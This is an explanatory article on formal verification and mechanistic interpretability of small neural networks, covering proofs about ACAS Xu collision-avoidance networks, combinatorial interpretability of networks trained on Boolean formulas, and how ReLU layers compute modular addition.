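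Reluplex ran out of time while checking that one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. For another network, it found an input that produces an advisory that should have been impossible given the previous one. This confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had also shown. The successful proofs are slightly less than certain because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that they never changed a result.

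### The rules and their coverage

Gopinath and colleagues applied their method to the network from the strong-right example, using 384,221 inputs with known answers. Fitting a tree took 45 seconds per layer on average. The table shows how many candidate rules they found in the first five layers, and how many recorded inputs the largest rule covered.

| Layer | Rules for "clear of conflict" | Inputs under largest rule | Rules for the four turns | Inputs under largest rule |
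|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 32,384 | 6,551 | 437 |
| 2 | 1,924 | 51,709 | 4,939 | 1,410 |
| 3 | 3,923 | 26,134 | 10,124 | 945 |
| 4 | 1,554 | 25,489 | 6,935 | 2,138 |
| 5 | 834 | 109,417 | 5,250 | 2,133 |

The largest rule covers 28% of the inputs, but the rules for turns are far narrower, and in the fifth layer they cover about ten inputs each on average. They are therefore a poor summary of how the network behaves when a collision is possible, which is when its output matters most.

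These 44,971 rules were candidates, and Gopinath and colleagues report a proof for only one, the largest. Reluplex could not prove this rule as it stood, but after two rounds of strengthening it succeeded within five minutes. The strengthened rule fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, so it is no longer as compact as the rule the tree produced. They do not report how many of the 109,417 inputs it still covers.

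### From neuron states to speeds and angles

A pilot or an engineer can't check a rule about neurons in the fifth layer against their knowledge of flying. Gopinath and colleagues translate the rule into conditions on the inputs by also fixing the on/off states of all neurons in the earlier layers. Each state then becomes an inequality in the inputs, as in the "why" answers of Woods and colleagues.

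One rule about neurons can become many rules about inputs this way. In the small example, "g₁ is on and g₂ is off" holds for some inputs with h₂ on and others with h₂ off, so it turns into two rules:

x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0
x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂

For the aircraft network, the combinations of earlier states that occurred for 5,532 of the 109,417 inputs gave 3,600 separate rules. Reluplex proved all of them in about a minute each, or roughly 60 hours of computing in total. The rules cover 1.4% of the recorded inputs, or about one and a half inputs per rule.

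Each of these rules can still contain more than two hundred inequalities, so the last step is to find a box inside the region, with a lowest and highest value for each input. In the credit network from earlier, one region has the conditions x₁ > 4, x₂ < 2 and x₁ − x₂ > 2.5. The third condition must hold even for the lowest income and the highest debt in the box, so if debts can go up to 2, incomes must start at 4.5. "Income above 4.5 and debt below 2" is a correct rule for approval, unlike the region's full ranges of income above 4 and debt below 2. However, the box leaves out some approved applicants, such as one with an income of 4.2 and a debt of 1. For the aircraft network, a linear program chooses the box with the largest total width, within the range of the recorded inputs that fit the rule.

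One of the boxes from the proved rules has these limits:

- distance between 38,439 and 53,629 feet
- θ between 2.46 and 2.83
- ψ = −3.14
- drone's speed between 217 and 434 feet per second
- intruder's speed between 900 and 1,200 feet per second

The intruder is behind the drone on the left and flying in the opposite direction, so the two aircraft are moving apart. The network always outputs "clear of conflict", which is correct.

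This box allows only one heading, as do 16 of the 20 boxes that Gopinath and colleagues list. The other four allow a range of only about half a degree. A real intruder would almost never have exactly the right heading, so a box that covers wide ranges of distance and speed may still apply to practically no encounters.

They also tested, one input at a time, which inputs of a recorded case could vary freely without breaking the neuron pattern. For an intruder 48,608 feet directly behind the drone and flying away from it, the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant to a second-layer pattern for "clear of conflict". Experts on the system confirmed that this property of the network was valid, and it was new to them.

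### Rules as steps in larger proofs

A rule about neurons can be useful in a proof even if nobody can interpret it. To prove that every input in a set A gets the answer B, we can prove that every input in A fits a neuron pattern, and that every input fitting the pattern gets B. The first proof involves only the layers up to the pattern, and the second can be reused for other sets whose inputs fit the same pattern.

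Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties of the aircraft network, all of which have "clear of conflict" as the answer. For the first property, a direct proof took 31 minutes. With the strengthened fifth-layer rule, the two halves of the proof took 2 and 5 minutes.

The second property covers intruders at least 12,000 feet away that are not roughly straight ahead and are flying in nearly the opposite direction. Katz and colleagues had needed 50 hours to prove it, and a new direct attempt timed out after 12 hours. The pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues used the states of those inputs to divide the set into pieces. They checked one group of pieces in an hour, and the slowest check in the other group took 2 hours and 10 minutes. For the third property, a similar division cut the time from five hours to about an hour and a half. But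 these checks ran in parallel, so the figures don't show how much total computing the patterns saved. The comparison for the first property is more convincing because it doesn't depend on dividing the work among many jobs.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are still used to test new solvers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which seven tools tried to prove or refute properties of many kinds of networks, including these. Tools earned 10 points for each correct result and lost 150 for each wrong one. The time limits for all the questions in one benchmark could total at most six hours, about an eighth of the time Reluplex had needed for a single ACAS Xu property in 2017.

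The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower limits on a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. When these limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and uses graphics processors to work on many of them simultaneously. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next contest for July 2026.

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the 2019 decision-pattern method into a tool that also accepts thresholds, such as "this neuron's output is at most 888.6". They mention ACAS Xu as an application, but their new experiments use other networks, mostly for images. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a rule with 12 thresholds covered 4,332 training images of fives, about 81% of those the network classified correctly. Marabou, a newer solver, proved this rule in 15 seconds. For a rule about twos, Marabou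 ruled out six of the nine other digits but ran out of time on the remaining three, in an attempt that took 20 minutes overall.

These proofs don't cover every input that fits a rule. Prophecy limits the search to inputs whose pixels and neuron outputs stay within the ranges found among the training images that fit the rule. A new image could meet all 12 thresholds and still lie outside the proof because one pixel is brighter than in any of those images. If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the ranges, if necessary to a single image, for which the proof is bound to succeed. A reported proof is therefore informative only if the ranges are reported too.

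Without a proof, a pure branch can be misleading. The same researchers fitted a tree to 263,168 neuron outputs from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. One branch predicted the model's mistakes correctly for all 21 training images it covered, but for only 36% of the test images it covered. With so many neurons and only a few hundred images, some combination of thresholds will fit the training data by chance.

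### Correct about the network, not about flying

A proved rule shows what the network does, but people still have to decide whether that is right. Katz and colleagues found that in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, "clear of conflict" could be the worst-scoring advisory even when the intruder was far away and much slower than the drone. They later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory.

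One of the 20 boxes from the proved rules needs the same kind of judgement. Its published limits include an intruder straight ahead, 20,134 feet away and flying towards the drone. At the speeds in the box, the two aircraft would meet in 15 to 20 seconds, yet the advisory is "clear of conflict". The range of directions may contain a misprint, such as a missing minus sign, but if it doesn't, the proof guarantees an answer that looks dangerous.

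A proof about one advisory does not establish that the drone will avoid a collision, because that depends on the whole series of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. Katz and colleagues therefore suggest combining their method with proofs about the aircraft's motion.

The rules also don't explain why the network learned to give these answers. The ACAS Xu networks do so largely because they were trained to imitate a table whose scores balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Another network trained on the same table could satisfy the same rule about distances and speeds with completely different neurons, just as the two XOR networks gave the same answers in different ways.

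## Boolean formulas: reading logic from the signs of the weights

Gopinath and colleagues found their aircraft rules by recording which neurons were on for several hundred thousand inputs. This step is unnecessary for some networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks with one hidden ReLU layer on Boolean formulas and recovered the formulas from the weights and biases alone.

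A Boolean formula combines inputs that are each 0 or 1, using AND, OR and NOT. The main type in these experiments is an OR of ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", which is also the form of the lists of clauses extracted from tabular classifiers. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, and each bracketed AND is a term. Adler and colleagues also tried formulas with negated inputs, formulas with AND and OR swapped, and a vision task with one-dimensional images.

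### One term on several neurons

As in the first XOR network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes "x₁ and x₂" on binary inputs. A network could compute every term this way, but it would need one neuron per term.

Adler and colleagues propose that trained networks use feature channel coding instead. The inputs of a term share a set of neurons, which is the term's code. Each neuron computes the AND of those inputs, and the output layer adds the results. In one of their examples, neurons 4 and 10 form the code for "x₃ and x₆". Both neurons have positive weights for x₃ and x₆ and a negative bias, so they turn on when both inputs are 1. The second neuron becomes useful when other terms use the same neurons.

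Suppose we add the terms "x₁ and x₄", coded on neurons 4 and 7, and "x₂ and x₅", coded on neurons 7 and 10:

h₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + x₄ + x₆ − 1)
h₇ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₄ + x₅ − 1)
h₁₀ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₅ + x₆ − 1)
y = h₄ + h₇ + h₁₀ − 1.5

The answer is "yes" when y > 0.

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₄ | h₇ | h₁₀ | y | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₆ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
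| x₃, x₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes | no |

In the second row, x₃ and x₄ belong to different terms, but both have a positive weight on neuron 4, so that neuron turns on and gives a false partial signal. The output is still correct because a true term turns on two neurons and the output needs more than one. Adler and colleagues describe a false partial signal for x₃ and x₄ in a trained network with 16 hidden neurons, whose codes overlap in a similar way.

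In the third row, three false signals add up and the answer is wrong. The same happens whenever exactly one input from each term is 1, as in 8 of the 64 possible input combinations. The other 56 answers are right.

Trained networks also contain neurons with negative output weights, which reduce such errors. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a corrective mechanism that suppresses spurious signals. In our network, we could add the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − x₅ − x₆ − 1) with an output weight of −1. When only x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, the neuron outputs 2 and lowers y from 1.5 to −0.5, which corrects the answer. A complete term adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the neuron's sum, so the neuron doesn't change any answer that was already right. But it corrects only one of the eight errors, and the other seven would need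 further neurons.

An investigator who looked only at neuron 4 would learn very little. It turns on for any two of its four inputs, but only two of the six possible pairs are terms in the formula. Its output is the same for x₃ and x₆ as for x₃ and x₄. A neuron like this, which helps represent several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from one possible explanation of it, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Our example has three terms and three neurons, so the terms didn't need to share neurons, and each neuron could have computed one term without errors.

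### Recovering the terms

We can see the order in the weight matrix as a whole. If we replace each weight in the example with its sign, the columns form pairs.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 4 | + | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Neuron 7 | + | + | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| Neuron 10 | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |

The columns for x₁ and x₄ match, as do those for x₂ and x₅, and those for x₃ and x₆. Grouping the matching columns gives the three terms.

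Trained weights are messier. They are rarely exactly zero, so somebody has to decide how small a weight must be to count as zero, and on neurons with negative output weights the inputs of one term often have different signs. The recovery algorithm of Adler and colleagues therefore doesn't demand identical signs. It compares the absolute values of the weights in two columns and groups inputs whose columns are strongly correlated. Suppose two inputs of the same term have these weights on four neurons, the last of which has a negative output weight:

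0.9, 0.1, 1.1, −0.8
1.0, −0.2, 0.9, 0.7

The two lists have a correlation of only 0.37, but their absolute values have a correlation of 0.95. Both inputs have large weights on the same three neurons, whatever the signs.

Matching columns shows which inputs belong together but not how the network combines them. ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) computes AND, while ReLU(x₃ + x₆) turns on if either input is 1. The two neurons have identical weights, so the investigator has to read the biases as well. Columns are also harder to match when an input occurs in several terms. If x₃ were part of a second term, its column would combine two codes and match neither exactly.

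Adler and colleagues report complete interpretations of several small trained networks, and repeat the claim in a later version, *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*. Such an interpretation can account for every term in the formula and still differ from the network's output on some inputs. In our three-neuron example, column matching recovers exactly the formula that the network approximates, but the network gives a different answer on one input in eight. To predict the network's errors, we also need to know how the codes overlap, which we can read from the weights too.

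### How codes form

When each term has four inputs, the standard code for a term is four positive weights on a neuron with a positive output weight. An exact AND of four inputs is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3). Kong, Subramanian and colleagues call the trained version a "soft" AND in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025). If the bias is closer to zero than −3, the neuron also gives a weaker output when only some of the four inputs are 1.

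Neurons with a negative output weight usually have one positive and three negative weights for each term. If all the weights have size 1, a complete term adds 1 − 3 = −2 to the neuron's sum and helps to keep it off, while the input with the positive weight, when active alone, adds 1 and helps to turn it on. The neuron therefore lowers the output mainly when no term is complete.

Adler and colleagues compared the sign patterns in trained networks with what chance would produce. If signs were random, four given weights would all be positive on one neuron in 16, and exactly one would be positive on one neuron in four. An untrained network with 16 neurons should therefore have about four neurons per term with exactly one positive weight, so a few such neurons are weak evidence of a code. Four positive weights are stronger evidence, especially if the same neurons also have a positive output weight.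 Trained networks also contain other combinations, such as two positive and two negative weights, which fit neither standard code.

As Kong and colleagues note, Adler's team found that the appearance of codes during training closely tracks improvements in accuracy. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) counted how many of the four weights would have to change for a neuron to carry a given code, and found that codes tend to develop on neurons that need few changes at the start. Such neurons are common, since with random signs and 16 neurons, each term starts with an average of one neuron that has all four signs positive and four neurons with a single wrong sign. Training then strengthens some of these candidates and rejects others, and it rejects them more often on neurons that already carry many codes.

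Their main subject was the "lottery ticket", a small part of a network that can be reset to its starting weights and trained alone to nearly the accuracy of the whole. In one run, the trained network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of the first-layer weights lowered this to 72.5%. But when Bebchuk and Shavit gave the same quarter of the weights their untrained starting values, accuracy was 85.6%, and retraining raised it to 96.3%. Their explanation is that removing the other weights had changed the sign patterns and created many codes before any retraining. (A single weight in their networks affects several inputs at once, because a further layer mixes the inputs first.)

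Retraining then moved some codes. One neuron would have carried codes for four terms, but retraining moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. The retrained network was about as accurate as the original, but many of its codes were different. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute Boolean formulas, mostly with 16 or 32 neurons and 8 or 16 terms.

### How many terms fit

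Sharing neurons becomes worthwhile when there are more terms than neurons. Sixteen neurons can form 16 · 15/2 = 120 pairs. We can give each pair its own two-input term, for 120 terms and 240 inputs, and keep the same weights, biases and output threshold as before. Two different pairs have at most one neuron in common, so two inputs from different terms turn on at most one neuron, while two inputs from the same term turn on two. The network therefore computes 120 ANDs with 16 neurons, and it is right for every input in which at most two values are 1.

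The network starts to make errors when three values equal 1. If they come from three different terms, the correct output is "no", but the network outputs "yes" for about 10.6% of the possible combinations of terms. These errors occur when the three pairs of neurons are linked to one another, for example because all three contain the same neuron. This agrees with the general account in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which sharing neurons is efficient when features are sparse (few are active at once) but causes interference. The trained networks have a harder task than our construction. In the data that Kodama and colleagues generated, for instance, the number of active inputs always exceeded the number a term needs.

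Longer codes give a true term a stronger signal, but they also use more neurons and overlap more. A network with a fixed number of neurons can therefore compute only a limited number of terms reliably, and errors must rise as more terms are added. Adler and colleagues derived such limits by counting how many codes can be packed together.

To test whether crowding causes the errors, Kong and colleagues changed the number of neurons without adding weights. They trained a network with 8 neurons on a formula with 8 terms of four inputs each. They then split every neuron in two and gave each half some of the original neuron's inputs, so the 16 new neurons had no more non-zero weights than the original 8. They gave all versions the same amount of further training.

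| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split with each term's inputs kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

The original network had clear codes for only four of the eight terms, while the network in the last row had them for all eight. Splitting helps because it makes collisions between terms rarer. Two terms with eight inputs between them can collide only on a neuron that receives all eight. After a random split, each new neuron receives a particular input with probability 1/2, and all eight with probability 1/256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128.

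Random splitting also separates inputs that should stay together. Kong and colleagues argue that this rarely matters because many neurons sample each term, but here there are only eight neurons. If we divide the 32 inputs of each neuron at random into equal halves, the four inputs of a given term stay together on about one neuron in ten, so the term has a 43% chance of being split on all eight. This probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows.

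The benefit of splitting levelled off beyond about 16 terms for a network that started with 8 neurons. Kong and colleagues also found that wider networks with the same number of non-zero weights classified images more accurately, with the largest gains where interference was high. But nobody knows the true features of a photograph, so only the Boolean experiments allow a direct check that the codes became cleaner.

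Theoretical work also examines how capacity grows with network size. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds for networks that compute with more features than neurons, and gave explicit constructions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares these with a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024). With n neurons per layer, the construction by Hänni and colleagues handles about n^1.5 features, and Adler and Shavit's handles close to n^2. For n = 1,000, that is about 32,000 compared with nearly a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's construction handles more because it applies a threshold after each stage, which removes small interfering signals before they add up. Training may not find networks as efficient as these hand-designed ones.

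A trained network can also appear to exceed its capacity when it doesn't. One model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the model's advantage to a noisy connection that mixes the inputs.

### Terms that are only hidden

Kodama and colleagues used readable codes to study unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. They treated one term of a formula as the knowledge to remove. After erasure, the network no longer recognised inputs that satisfied this term but still recognised the others.

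They compared several methods of erasing a term. Gradient ascent raises the network's loss on examples of the term. The task vector method subtracts from the network's weights the change that extra training on the term would cause. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the term. They then trained each network on the other terms only and checked whether it recognised at least 80% of the examples of the erased term within 60 passes through the data. The distance in the table compares the direction of the term's weights on positive neurons before and after erasure. A distance of 0 means the same direction, and 1 means no similarity.

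| Erasure method | Distance | Runs in which the term returned | Median passes until it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 46% | 37 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 83% | 14 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0% | – |

The first two methods had left the code almost untouched, and the term often returned even though the new training data contained no examples of it. Random drift is an unlikely explanation, because over 90% of the length of the weight changes during retraining lay along the line of the changes during erasure. For random changes to four weights, the average would be about 42%.

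Reading the weights thus revealed something that testing the outputs would have missed. But reading only the weights can also mislead. If we change the bias of ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) to −2, the neuron never turns on for binary inputs, yet the columns for x₃ and x₆ still match. An investigator would still find the term in the weights, even though the network no longer detects it.

### When the signs are not enough

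In all the examples so far, except the lottery ticket networks, each column of the weight matrix belongs to one input of the formula. The later layers of a deep network don't receive such clean inputs. Bebchuk and Shavit imitate this by mixing the inputs before they reach the hidden neurons. With two inputs, for instance, the neurons might receive

u = x₃ + x₆
v = x₃ − x₆

The AND neuron is then ReLU(u − 1), with weights of 1 for u and 0 for v. These weights don't show that the neuron depends on two inputs, but multiplying them by the mixing matrix recovers the weights of 1 for both x₃ and x₆. In Bebchuk and Shavit's example, the trained weights also had no visible structure, and the codes appeared only after this multiplication.

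They could do this because they knew which inputs the formula used and how the network mixed them. In an ordinary deep network, an investigator would first have to find the features that earlier layers produce. Adler and colleagues' results for deeper networks are preliminary, and their method has not removed this problem. The tasks also favour the method, because a Boolean formula has a definite list of terms to find, while "this photograph shows a dog" may not.

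Many interpretability researchers instead describe features as directions in activation space, whose coordinates are the outputs of a layer's neurons. *Cracking the code* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025), a post for general readers, presents its approach as a move beyond this geometry. The two descriptions overlap considerably. In our three-neuron network, x₃ adds (1, 0, 1) to the neurons' sums and x₁ adds (1, 1, 0). We can read these lists as codes that share neuron 4 or as directions 60 degrees apart. The code immediately shows which neuron produces the false signal. But a feature with middling weights on every neuron has no clear code, though its direction is still well defined.

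Independent experiments suggest that training doesn't always produce codes on a few neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks with a narrow hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The networks learned simple circuits whose weights took essentially two values, but the circuits were dense instead of confined to small sets of neurons. This doesn't contradict the results on formulas with separate terms, because in this task every input belongs to many pairs and every pair has its own output.

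The post *Computation in Superposition* tested a hand-built mechanism on a network that had to recognise pairs of names. The trained network used the predicted mechanism only in part, and some of its neurons followed another strategy, which can store any number of pairs with just two neurons. One way to do this is to number the pairs and, for first name i and last name j, compute

h₁ = ReLU(i − j)
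h₂ = ReLU(j − i)
y = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂

The output is positive exactly when i = j, so the network classifies every pair correctly. Every first name has a positive weight on h₁ and a negative weight on h₂, and every last name has the reverse. The signs therefore show only whether a name is a first or a last name, while the sizes of the weights encode which first name goes with which last name.

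## Modular addition: weights that follow cosine waves

The signs of the weights also reveal little in networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the main steps by which a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) does modular addition. The transformer places the numbers on a circle and turns addition into rotation. They described the inputs and outputs of its ReLU layer, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained that step for a simpler transformer with p = 59.

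A transformer's attention mechanism normally controls how much each part of the input contributes. Yip and colleagues fixed these shares, so attention only averages the learned vectors for a and b. The average goes into 512 ReLU neurons, whose outputs give a score for each of the 59 possible answers, and the model picks the answer with the highest score. The model also has a path around the ReLU layer, but we can treat it as a network with one hidden layer because the steps before the ReLU are linear and that path usually accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the scores. Each neuron then has 59 input weights, shared by a and b, and 59 output weights.

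### Waves in the weight table

A neuron's input weights for the numbers 0 to 5 might be

1.00, 0.29, −0.83, −0.77, 0.39, 0.99

These weights are the values of cos(2π · 12a/59). They look irregular because increasing a by 1 moves 12/59 of a turn along the wave, or about 73 degrees, so neighbouring numbers get very different weights. If we list the numbers in steps of five (0, 5, 10, 15), the weights are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and the wave becomes visible. Other neurons need other steps, so no single reordering makes the whole table look smooth.

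A Fourier transform finds such waves without guessing. Any list of 59 numbers is the sum of a constant and 29 cosine waves, one for each whole number of turns over the list from 1 to 29. The number of turns is the wave's frequency, and the angle at which it starts is its phase. To measure the wave with frequency k, we multiply the entry at position a by cos(2πka/59) and add up the results, then do the same with the sine. The two totals give the wave's height and phase. For the neuron above, only frequency 12 has a nonzero height, so a frequency, a height and a phase describe all 59 weights.

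The trained weights were nearly this simple. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a single frequency explained over 96% of the variance in most neurons' sums and over 98% of the variance in their output weights. The neurons used only four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. A neuron's input and output weights almost always had the same frequency, and the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. If we write ω for 2π times the frequency divided by 59 and ignore the heights, a neuron with phase φ therefore has

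input weight for the number a: cos(ωa + φ)
output weight for the answer c: cos(ωc + 2φ)

### How the ReLU layer doubles an angle

The neuron adds its input weights for a and b. By a standard identity,

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

The factor with a − b is the same for every neuron of this frequency, so we can ignore it for now. With x = ω(a + b)/2, the neuron's output is ReLU(cos(x + φ)). The network needs the angle ω(a + b), which is twice x, so the layer has to double x.

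For the answer c = 0, the output weight is cos(2φ), and the score is the sum of ReLU(cos(x + φ)) · cos(2φ) over all the neurons. When there are many neurons with phases all around the circle, this sum approximates an integral, apart from a constant factor:

∫ ReLU(cos(x + φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2x), for φ from −π to π

To prove this, we substitute θ = x + φ, which turns cos(2φ) into cos(2θ)cos(2x) + sin(2θ)sin(2x). The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is even and sin(2θ) is odd. This leaves cos(2x) times the integral of cos θ · cos(2θ) from −π/2 to π/2, and that integral is 2/3.

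A few neurons are enough to get close to the exact value. With five evenly spaced phases and x = 0, the ReLU outputs are 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309, and the output weights are 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309 and −0.809. The products add up to 0.5. Each neuron covers a fifth of the circle, so we multiply by 2π/5 and get 0.628, compared with an exact value of 0.667.

| Number of phases | x = 0° | x = 45° | x = 90° |
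|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.628 | −0.017 | −0.739 |
| 9 | 0.656 | −0.003 | −0.688 |
| 25 | 0.665 | 0.000 | −0.669 |
| Exact integral | 0.667 | 0 | −0.667 |

For any other answer c, the same calculation gives (2/3)cos(2x − ωc), which is (2/3)cos(ω(a + b − c)). This is highest when c equals a + b, after wrapping around.

We still have to put back the factor 2cos(ω(a − b)/2). When it is negative, it reverses the sign inside every ReLU. This has the same effect as adding π to every phase, which leaves cos(2φ) unchanged, so only the size of the factor matters. Apart from a constant, the score is

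|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The first part is close to zero when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle for that frequency. The frequency then contributes almost nothing, so the network has to rely on the other frequencies.

In principle, one frequency and five neurons are enough for p = 59. With frequency 1 and the five phases above, the layer's error in the doubled angle is at most 1.5 degrees. Neighbouring answers are 6.1 degrees apart, so the right answer has the highest score for all 3,481 pairs. But its lead is at most about half a percent, so a small disturbance to the weights would cause errors. Several frequencies give a much larger lead. If the waves with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 each contribute at full strength, the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores above 1.89.

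### What the weights guarantee

Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the layer's error without running the layer on any inputs. They treated each neuron as a rectangle whose width is the neuron's weight in the sum and whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at any point the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from that phase. They added up the largest possible error from each rectangle, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. The total doesn't depend on a, b or c, so the bound holds for all their values.

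The table compares this bound with the error they measured by trying every input. Both are percentages of the average size of the integral.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Bound from the weights | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

A bound below 100% shows that the integral describes the layer better than an estimate of zero would. The bound also takes little computation. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications, because each of the layer's 512 neurons receives a vector of 128 numbers. Yip and colleagues aimed to look at each weight and each pair about once, which comes to about 69,000 steps, ignoring constant factors. The difference between these two counts grows with p.

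The bounds are still more than ten times the measured errors because the method adds up the worst cases, whereas overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the real layer. Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to account for this cancellation. The bounds in the table also cover only part of the calculation. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the table covers the |z|/2 half, which produces the whole integral. For the complete ReLU, the figures in their appendix imply a bound of about 130% for frequency 12, which is uninformative, and 80% to 95% for the other three. Yip and colleagues did not extend the bounds to the model's final scores, so the bounds do not yet prove that the model adds correctly.

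Yip and colleagues call the spacing of the phases roughly uniform, but for frequency 12 the gaps between neighbouring phases had a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. If the phases were placed at random, the standard deviation of the gaps would be about equal to the mean, so the spacing was hardly more regular than chance. Yet we estimate that the same number of random phases with equal weights would typically give an error of about 25%, not 5%. The sum must therefore be balanced in some way that the individual gaps don't show.

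He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, measured this balance in a feedforward network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on addition modulo 23. Among neurons with the same frequency, the averages of cos(φ), cos(2φ), cos(3φ) and cos(4φ), and of the corresponding sines, were all close to zero, so errors from different neurons largely cancel. Each neuron also had a single frequency and an output phase twice its input phase, so these patterns don't depend on the parts specific to a transformer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that even random phases are enough if the network is wide. When each neuron's two input phases are chosen independently at random and its output phase is their sum, the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as neurons are added.

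Yip and colleagues repeated their analysis on 150 more transformers with different random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, apart from neurons dominated by a constant. These 100 models used 358 frequencies, and for 82% of those frequencies, all the measured integration errors were below 0.1 (the average size of the integral is 0.85). The account therefore fits most of the models closely, but a substantial minority deviate from it.

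### The Clock and the Pizza

The score formula with the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* by Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023). They found that networks trained on the same additions can reach perfect accuracy in different ways, depending on their design.

Nanda and colleagues had described a method that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It adds the angles of a and b to get a point on the rim of the circle. The score is cos(ω(a + b − c)), which doesn't depend on the difference between a and b. Adding angles requires multiplying the two inputs' coordinates, which ordinary attention can do. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle, and works out which "slice" it falls in. This needs only an average and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The method works poorly for pairs of opposite points, because their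 midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different.

Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention. In the constant-attention network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. To measure this, they divided the score's variation among pairs with the same difference by its overall variation. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. They also removed all but one of the circles on which each network places its numbers. The constant-attention network then gave the right answer for 32.8% of pairs and failed completely at certain differences. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while the ordinary-attention network's was 100%.

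They then trained many networks with settings between the two designs. More attention made the Clock more likely, and wider networks needed more attention to produce it. The change between the two algorithms was fairly sharp, but some networks may combine both.

### Are they really two algorithms?

Yip and colleagues' results complicate the distinction. Their model had constant attention, so it should have used the Pizza method, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its scores and the Pizza formula only 86%. The Clock formula fit better because each neuron also had a second, weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had found the same double-frequency waves in their network's number vectors but concluded that they had little effect on its answers.

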